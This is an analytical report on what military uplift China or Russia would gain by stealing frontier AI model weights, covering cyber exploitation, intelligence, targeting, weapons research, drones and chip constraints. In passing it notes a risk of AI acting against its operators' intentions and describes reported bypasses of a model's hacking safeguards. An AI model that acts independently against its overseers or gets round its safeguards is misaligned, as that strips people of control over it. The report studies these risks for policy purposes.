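METR's measure of task length, known as the time horizon, can turn a gap in months into a gap in ability, as in the earlier comparison of open and closed models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over eight months it would grow by:

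2^(8 / 3.6) ≈ 4.7

The longest tasks METR has reported that a public model can do would take a skilled person 27 hours. If the American model can do tasks that long, a model eight months behind can do tasks that would take that person a little under six hours.

This assumes that the domestic model trails by eight months on the tasks in question, that the growth rate held throughout those months, and that the thief has as much computing power as METR's testers and equally good scaffolding. The factor is sensitive to the growth rate, and falls to 2.2 with the seven-month doubling time that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025. The recent rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent, which would put the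 factor between about 4 and 5.5. The estimates in hours are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make those estimates wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The factor of 4.7 describes a stolen model on the day of its release, but units would start with a smaller advantage. In the starting case, the domestic model in service when the stolen one arrives is seven months behind it, which gives a factor of about 3.8. The factor falls to about two halfway through the window, and by the end the stolen model has no advantage, so preparation for any task that needs the full lead has to be finished by the time the model is ready.

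METR calculates these horizons from tasks that are mostly in software and have answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An eight-month lead could therefore be very useful to a team writing guidance software but much less useful to a staff officer judging what an enemy commander will do.

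## Which military tasks would gain most

A stolen model would help most with tasks that need the best reasoning available, and would do little to speed up work delayed by missing data, slow paperwork or a shortage of missiles.

Much of the public evidence comes from American forces, which have used frontier models in war. Most accounts compare work with a language model to work without one, so an analyst has to infer how much more a model that is a few months ahead would add.

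### RAND's five problems

Some of the largest gains anyone has proposed appear in testimony that Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, gave to a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, considers what would follow if developers built AI that matched or exceeded people across a wide range of mental work. He sees five problems:

1. A state might suddenly acquire a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a hacking ability so good that a first strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back through its own networks.
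2. AI might shift the conditions of military competition, for example by favouring forces that find over forces that hide.
3. It might guide people without expert training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. It might act independently, against its operators' intentions.
5. The race to build it might cause a war, partly because governments act on what they believe a rival can do.

Mitre does not discuss theft, but the value of a stolen model would differ across the five problems. A wonder weapon is the one where a lead of a few months could decide a war, so a theft that supplied such a weapon would be extremely valuable. On the second problem, Mitre points to the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, a stolen model would mainly help an army that could reorganise itself around it.

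The third problem matters little for the PLA, since China already has weapons scientists. The fourth is partly a danger to the thief, which would be running a model it hadn't trained and might not understand. The fifth concerns the United States, which might react to a theft as if its rival had gained a great deal, even if the rival had gained very little.

Armies reorganise slowly. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, recalls that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. Steckler expects that a major war would remove many of the barriers to using AI but leave some technical and industrial ones.

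### Cyber operations

Hacking has prompted the most visible action by officials and developers who believe frontier models are dangerous. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and repair flaws in important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk. It also noted that models had been good at hacking throughout 2025.

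Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities, as sceptics suspected. It distinguishes finding flaws in software from exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had judged the two models equal had relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview also completed one of UK AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

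The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so the organisations may just have searched harder. In curl, an unusually thoroughly checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate its model.

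If Epoch AI is right, a thief who wanted only to find security flaws might have done nearly as well by running a free model many times. The theft would have helped a team more if it knew of a flaw but could not exploit it.

Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is measured against the trend of leading models, and the Chinese models that form the PLA's baseline trail that trend. If they had been six months behind it and kept pace, they would have needed about 13 months to match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score in October suggests they may have needed only about half that time to match it on exploitation. GLM-5.3's narrow lead over Mythos 5 on the CyberGym benchmark is poor evidence that the two are equal, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the benchmark's practical ceiling.

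Hacking also suits a stolen model better than most military work, because the model doesn't need the army's records of its trucks and pilots. Hackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so they don't have to spend months learning when to trust the model.

The main gap in the evidence is how well models perform against a competent defender. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Mitre's wonder weapon would have to defeat a state's best-defended systems, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview was close to being one.

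The owner's response would reduce the gain further. Project Glasswing gave American companies a head start on fixing flaws in their software, so a thief who took the model in April would have found fewer usable flaws as the months passed. Old equipment that nobody updates would have stayed vulnerable for longer.

#### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to that model or to Fable 5, a publicly released model with safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

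The Commerce Department relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

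Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a bypass. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all releases of new frontier models.

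On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic then said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

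The order is good evidence that senior officials took the danger of foreign access seriously, because they were willing to interrupt a product with a very large number of users. The concern extended to a second developer, which said on the day of the exemption that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

The Commerce Department's letter is much weaker evidence of how highly officials value the model as a military asset. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also covered citizens of allied countries, as well as Chinese and Russian ones. Commerce may have chosen the military-intelligence rule mainly because it let the department act quickly, by a private letter to one company.

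Politics may also have played a part. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Neither the order nor Anthropic's objection shows how valuable the weights would be to a thief. The order restricted access, and officials published no comparison between these models and the ones China already had. Anthropic objected that the bypass unlocked little, but a thief with the weights would not need a bypass. Lifting the restriction on customers did not change what the weights can do, so it is no sign that the model had become less valuable.

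### American experience with Maven

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-known American military system that uses frontier models. It puts intelligence from many sources on a single map, marks possible targets, and helps staff choose a weapon and send the order. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began.

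Maven achieved its most impressive result before it had a frontier language model. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022, 20 soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024. The hundredfold reduction in staff must therefore have come from other sources, mainly shared data, software that recognises objects in images, and better working methods. An army that has not made those changes might gain more from them than from stealing a model.

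In 2026, the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months of the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

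The change to Maven probably took less than five months, even though Michael had said earlier that connecting a new model to classified networks took a lot of work. A thief might need longer to field a model without the developer's help.

The change is less informative about uplift. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was a party to the dispute, and he reported preferences rather than measurements. The models he compared were also all American and near the frontier. A test of uplift would have replaced Claude with a model eight months older and measured what changed.

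### Intelligence analysis

Language models let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of objects that other software has detected. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, expects the models to help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. A better general model should help most with this task, because interpreting intentions requires reasoning from incomplete and contradictory reports.

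Somebody has to collect the reports before an analyst can do any of that. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. In 100 hours of such work, a model that doubled the speed of analysis would save an hour and a half. If a military connected its data and cut the 97 hours to three, the same model would save an hour and a half out of six, or a quarter of the time. The value of a stolen model therefore depends on how well the PLA has already organised its information.

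A model's usefulness also depends on the software around it. One US official reported doing in 20 minutes, with a paid Claude account at home, what took four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's own AI platform let staff chat with a model but not build agents or connect it to their email. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it is far larger than an eight-month gap between models would likely produce. A stolen model on a closed military network could face the same restrictions.

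A model's military value also depends on how far users can trust its output. In a 2025 study of AI for military decisions, CSET warned that language models can present false information confidently and make users more willing to accept bad recommendations. It added that enemy deception and unevenly placed sensors can skew the data. A better model might detect more contradictions, but it could not recover information that no sensor had collected.

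A stolen model might add more to difficult analysis, such as working out a new weapon's purpose from scattered technical papers, than to translation and summaries. The American accounts describe this kind of help but do not measure how often it leads to a correct conclusion.

### Planning and command support

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could speed up two planning tasks as much as it sped up targeting. One is supplying artillery units with ammunition. The other is the air tasking cycle, in which American planners match targets with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. The cycle takes 72 hours, which frustrated General Tommy Franks when he wanted to strike targets sooner during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

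The proposed systems do not exist yet, so the gains are estimates. The main obstacle in both cases is access to data about the military's own forces. A planner might find two aircraft that can carry a particular missile and two pilots who are free to fly them, but still need to know whether those pilots are qualified to use that missile. The answer may be in a spreadsheet at the squadron, and a more intelligent model could not look it up unless somebody had connected the spreadsheet to the system.

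Much of the remaining work does not need a language model. Assigning aircraft to targets resembles the scheduling problem that delivery companies such as UPS and FedEx solve with specialised software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect data management and narrowly designed AI tools to provide the solution, rather than one large language model that handles everything.

A language model would help most with writing the orders. Writing them takes about six hours of the 72-hour cycle, so doing it instantly would shorten the cycle by about 8 per cent. A Chinese model that can write in a rigid format could probably save most of those hours too, so a stolen model would add little.

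The harder part of command is judging what the enemy will do. CSET calls this uncertainty irreducible, because there is little data about combat and no accurate model of how people behave in it. A frontier model might still suggest courses of action that a tired staff had missed. Nobody has a good way to score such suggestions, so even the country that stole the model might struggle to tell whether its plans had improved.

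### Targeting

The most widely repeated figures for the military value of language models concern targeting. By these figures, the United States could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Project Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 once Claude was connected. GZERO Media (2026) gives the last two figures in a summary of an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project. CSIS traces the fivefold gain from language models to a single unnamed official in that book, so the repeated reports are not independent evidence for it.

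The gain in processing was also much larger than the gain in strikes. American forces hit 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day on average. Computer vision alone could have supported that rate, if the official's figures are right. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry 2026) puts the first day's total at roughly 1,000 targets and the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003, which is a substantial improvement but far less than fiftyfold.

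Processing more targets than an army can strike still has some value, because commanders can choose the best ones and need fewer staff. But the army still faces other limits, including supply. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, questioned whether American supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. Steckler adds that faster strikes did not bring strategic success in Iran.

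Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch. Manson describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the system had chosen them. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also says that people under time pressure struggle to verify such recommendations independently.

The totals do not show whether the targets were correct. On the first day of the campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had found the United States responsible. A stolen model would be valuable in targeting if it prevented errors that a domestic model would make, but the public figures measure only speed.

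The PLA could probably get much of the fivefold gain from domestic models, without a stolen one, provided it had a system like Maven to put them in. Manson's book had appeared by spring 2026, so the official was presumably describing a version of Claude from 2025 or very early 2026. By summer 2026, Chinese models had roughly matched American models of that age on general tests.

### Weapons research

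The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Steckler quotes, predicts that AI-enabled "capability development" will help redefine military affairs within a decade. A frontier model could help weapons designers write simulations, check calculations and search technical papers. Even a short lead might be enough for a single design problem, because it only has to be solved once.

Physical work limits the time a model can save. Suppose a missile project spends six months on calculation, then 18 months building and testing prototypes. A stolen model that halved the calculation time would shorten the project from 24 months to 21. If a domestic model could cut the calculation to four months, using the stolen model would save only one more month.

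The gain would be much larger if the better model helped the engineers avoid a failed prototype or found a design they would never have tried. It is unclear whether current models can do this for weapons. Test scores are mixed evidence, because designing a weapon requires both expert-level science, where Chinese models were close to American ones, and difficult programming, where they were well behind. The best data on how materials and engines behave may also be secret, in which case the stolen model would not have learned from it.

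### AI research

Banerjee argues that theft adds little except in AI research. Better models produced by that research might help with every other task on this list, but only after the thief had done the research, trained a new model and fielded it.

Mitre asks senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of the profession. A state that stole such a model would need the chips to run it. If each copy ran on 32 H100s and did the work of 50 programmers at once, matching a million programmers would take 640,000 chips, with about eight times the estimated computing power of China's Horinger site. If each copy could do the work of 500, 64,000 chips would be enough, and Horinger could run every copy. These figures are assumptions about a model that may not resemble today's, but they show how much the number of programmers a state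 could match depends on efficient software as well as on the number of chips.

AI research has the widest range of plausible gains, because the evidence on whether AI speeds it up is mixed. The gains could be very small if the stolen model had already been released, or larger than those from all other uses combined if it was unreleased and could automate research.

### Drones and other small systems

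Autonomy would be valuable on drones because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Steckler describes cheap, partial solutions from Ukrainian companies, including a $300 guidance module that keeps a drone heading for its target after the pilot loses contact. A 2025 CSIS study found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their strikes were still imprecise.

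These gains came from small, specialised programs. Frontier models are too large to run on a small drone, and reasoning models respond too slowly. Even the best object-recognition programs that fit on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Smoke, rain and decoys cause further errors, and developers have little real battlefield data for training better programs.

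A stolen model could help small drones indirectly, by writing control software, labeling training images or training a smaller model through distillation. But Chinese models can already do these jobs, and distilling from a stronger model would not remove the limits on what a small drone can run. Larger aircraft and ships have room for more computers, so they might eventually benefit more.

### The tasks compared

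The ratings below are judgments, not measurements. They compare a stolen model with the PLA's domestic models in late 2026, and assume the PLA has enough chips to run the stolen model for a small team but not for every headquarters.

| Task | Expected uplift | Strength of evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Large, but perhaps for only a few months | Moderate: tests on real flaws and simulated networks | Competent defenders and repairs |
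| Intelligence analysis | Small for routine work, moderate for hard problems | Weak: users' accounts | Access to data and time to check answers |
| Planning and command support | Small | Weak: proposals for systems that do not exist yet | Data on the army's own forces |
| Targeting | Small | Moderate that AI adds speed, weak that a better general model adds more | Sensors, weapons and human checking |
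| Weapons research | Uncertain, possibly large on a single problem | Very weak | Physical testing and secret data |
| AI research | Small with a released model, possibly very large with an unreleased one | Weak and mixed | Chips for running the model and for experiments |
| Drones and other small systems | Very small | Moderate: battlefield use of small programs | Size, power and speed of on-board computers |

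## Russia, whose own models are weaker

Russian AI companies trail the American leaders by more than Chinese companies do, but Russia can download the same open-weight models as China. A stolen American model would add only what those models lack, so the weakness of Russia's own models does not make a theft worth more to Russia.

Analysts have published very little about what Russia would gain from a stolen model. One of the few relevant pieces, KCSI's *If you can't beat them, steal*, argues that Russia's technological weakness has made theft essential. But its AI examples are of Russian operatives using models that anyone can download or use online, and it does not estimate what stolen weights would add. An estimate has to combine evidence on Russia's models, chips and weapons that researchers collected for other purposes.

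### GigaChat and YandexGPT

Russia's best-known language models are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the internet company Yandex. At the start of 2025, neither was close to the frontier. According to The Moscow Times (2025), Sber said that after further training GigaChat MAX would surpass Gemma 2-9B, a small open model from Google.

That June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reviewed GigaChat's published scores in issue 417 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He found that the open-weight versions did much worse than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The closed versions did far better, but he distrusted those results because the score on one programming test jumped from 38 to 87 per cent.

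The Russian models trailed DeepSeek's even on mathematics problems written in Russian. In December 2025, Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500* table listed GigaChat 2 Max at 70 per cent and YandexGPT 5 Pro at 68 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 scored 97 per cent, and its V3, which is not a reasoning model and was by then about a year old, scored 88 per cent.

GigaChat improved a great deal in 2026. Sber published these scores, in per cent, with *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, its open-weight flagship:

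| Test | GigaChat 3.1 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Completing jobs by typing commands (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Tasks in Russian (MERA Text) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

On average across 15 tests, GigaChat 3.5 nearly matched a DeepSeek model from late 2025. Sber did not compare it with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which had come out in April 2026. GigaChat trailed the older DeepSeek model most on Terminal-Bench 2, probably the closest of the tests to automated hacking.

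Anton Frolov, who runs Sber's work on generative AI, said in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. He blamed limited access to advanced chips (Feshchuk, 2026, *Sberbank on the Pace and Main Directions of AI Model Development in Russia*). Sber's chief executive, German Gref, also put the lag behind China at six months and feared it would persist (Govorit Moskva, *German Gref Says Russian Neural Networks Lag Behind Chinese AI Models*).

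Sber has an interest in making the gap look small. Sokolov reports in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* that a website linked to the Russian government put it at three to five years in December 2025. That figure is for generative AI development in general, which may include chips and industry as well as models. For models alone, Sber's estimate fits its test results better, though GigaChat is further behind on some tasks than the average suggests.

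### What Russia can download

Russian businesses already use foreign open-weight models on a large scale. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models accounted for only 54 per cent of the tokens processed on its cloud platform for businesses, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Qwen had 21 per cent, DeepSeek 13.5 per cent and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 7.5 per cent. These figures show that Russian organisations can run foreign models and are willing to use them. They do not prove that customers found those models better, because price and ease of payment explain some of the demand.

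If the best downloadable model is Chinese, Russia's baseline is about the same as China's. In the earlier example of 100 engineering tasks, a stolen model completed 80 and the best Chinese model 74. Suppose Russia's GigaChat completes 60. The stolen model would complete 20 more than GigaChat, but Russia could already complete 14 of those by downloading the Chinese model for free.

#### Evidence of military use

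Researchers found that APT28, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, had built malware that used a Qwen model to generate commands during an attack. This is one of the clearest cases of Russian military use of an open-weight language model. According to KCSI, the unit used a copy on servers belonging to Hugging Face, an American-based company, rather than running the model itself. The model had 32 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek's R1. The case suggests that a small, free model was good enough for the job, although a better one might have made the attacks more effective.

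Evidence from the rest of the armed forces is thinner. In *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reports that Russian developers adapt Llama, Qwen and Mistral's models for military use on closed networks. But the paper names no language model that Russian units have in service. Much of its detailed evidence on language models concerns civilian companies and job advertisements, and Bondar uses it to predict what the military will do.

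Russian specialists rate their military's text-processing AI at 1 to 3 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, a range that indicates early research. They rate its image and sensor processing at 6 to 9. CSIS found no certified Russian military system for processing text in operational use.

#### The policy of using Russian AI

In November 2025, President Putin said that defence and the security services must rely exclusively on Russian AI. If officials enforced that rule against China's Qwen but secretly made an exception for a stolen American model, the theft would add much more, because the stolen model would replace GigaChat rather than Qwen.

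There is little sign that Russian military planners are strict about using foreign technology. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a database of parts recovered from Russian weapons, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* used it to identify 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors. Planners who accept American processors would probably accept a Chinese model too.

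#### Cooperation with China

China helps Russia obtain chips as well as models. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of the 705 components, but about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China in 2023, according to *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a study by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. In 2024, Russian and Chinese officials publicly acknowledged talks about the military use of AI. In January 2025, Putin told Sber to work more closely with Chinese partners on AI.

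CSIS says China has the better technology and limits its help to Russia according to its own interests. None of the cooperation CSIS lists involves China giving Russian forces a model withheld from the public. If China did so, Russia's baseline would rise.

### Enough chips for small teams

Russia has far less computing power than China. Its national AI strategy sets a target of one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) of capacity by 2030, up from 0.073. That target equals roughly 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if the government counts at the high precision that scientific computing requires, or about 1,000 if it counts at the lower precision that AI models use. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the estimated capacity of Horinger, the single Chinese site described earlier.

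Much of the existing equipment is also old. Yandex and Sber built their main supercomputers before the heaviest sanctions and equipped them largely with Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, according to Phoenix's *The Vanished Power* (2026), a Chinese commentary.

Russia could still run a few copies of a stolen model. In December 2025, the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled a server that holds up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States bans from export to Russia. A fully equipped server would have about 2.8 terabytes of chip memory, enough to run the two-terabyte model assumed in the earlier estimate. One server could therefore support a team of hackers or weapons designers. Sokolov does not report how many of these servers exist, and argues that Russia cannot obtain smuggled hardware on a large scale.

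Reports in 2024 described shipments to Russia, through India, of servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. Kontur estimates that sanctioned electronics cost Russian buyers twice the pre-war price. Assuming, based on that doubling, that a chip comparable to an H100 costs $60,000, $300 million would buy 5,000 of them. At 32 chips per copy, those chips could run about 150 copies of a stolen model if they were used for nothing else.

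That would be plenty for specialist teams but not nearly enough for an assistant in every headquarters. Russia also couldn't easily recover the cost by selling access to the model because, as Banerjee points out, it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices.

War also makes large data centres risky. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Sber and Yandex data centres that held about 11 per cent of Russia's capacity. Full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A single server would be much easier to hide or move.

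### Where theft would help Russian forces

Hacking is Russia's most promising use for a stolen model. It needs few chips, and Russian military intelligence already has units that know how to use a better model. In the tests of July 2026, the best American models were much better than Kimi K3 at exploiting real flaws. Russian hackers could download K3, so a stolen model would have helped them about as much as it would have helped Chinese hackers.

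Russia may be slightly worse off since October, when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its K3.1 Pro model with reduced hacking ability. Beijing could ask the company for the stronger version, if it still exists, but Moscow has no authority over it.

Russia could also use a stolen model to work on a single difficult problem in weapons design, which would take little computing power, though nobody has published a test of how well models do such work for Russian designers. Influence operations also need little computing power. T2COM (2025), a US Army briefing, reports that Russian networks already use language models to spread disinformation abroad. A stolen model would add little to these operations, because free models already write fluent propaganda.

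#### Drones

Most Russian firepower now depends on drones that could not run a frontier model on board. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, a deputy head of Russia's drone forces, said that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions in Ukraine. The V2U, one of the most advanced Russian drones, reportedly finds targets by running YOLOv5, a small, openly available object-recognition program, on an Nvidia module.

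Experts disagree about how independent such drones are. CSIS judges that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, partly because recent examples had no equipment for communicating with an operator. Kontur, writing six months later, knew of no fully autonomous Russian drones and said the V2U had only some autonomous functions. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes an attack on 6 July 2026 in which a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians. If Dubow is right, Russia developed a drone that can do this while well behind in frontier models.

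#### Headquarters and paperwork

Some of Russia's largest gains in command have come from ordinary software. Glaz/Groza, which doesn't require a language model, takes a target's position from a drone, calculates how to aim the artillery and sends the result to the gun crew. According to CSIS, it has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

Russian commanders spend over 55 per cent of their time during planning and operations preparing, presenting and approving documents. A stolen American model could save many hours by drafting these documents, but a downloaded Qwen or GigaChat could probably do most of the drafting. The military would still have to approve a system for classified work and find the chips to run it, whichever model it chose.

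Secrecy would slow the wider use of a stolen model. Volunteers and civilian engineers have created much of Russia's most useful battlefield software, often sharing problems and fixes through Telegram groups. The government could not give them stolen American weights without a serious risk of exposure. A small official team might start using the model sooner because of Russia's tolerance for risk. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology at CNAS, has argued that Russia's eagerness to catch up could lead it to take greater risks with AI, Fox News reports. Skipping most of the testing would save time but make the team more likely to miss a planted flaw.

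### Russia and China compared

The ranges for China in this table come from the tests and estimates described earlier. The entries on chips are judgments.

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of domestic models behind American ones | About 3 to 8 months | About 12 months, by Sber's estimate |
| Lag of downloadable models behind American ones | About 3 to 8 months | The same |
| Chips for small teams | Plentiful | Probably enough, mostly through smuggling |
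| Chips for use across the forces | Scarce | Far too few |

A stolen model would therefore help a small Russian team about as much as a small Chinese team. Without it, China's main advantage is access to its own closed-weight models, which can be only slightly better than the models anyone can download. On Epoch AI's general index, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, and Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 four weeks later. In this case, Russia would have been about a month behind China.

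The two countries differ much more in how they could use a model that speeds up AI research. China might have enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas, and could then build better models of its own. Russia could run some copies but would have few chips left for experiments. Stealing an unreleased model might therefore help China compete with the United States in AI, while Russia would probably get more from using it to hack or to work on a few weapons problems.
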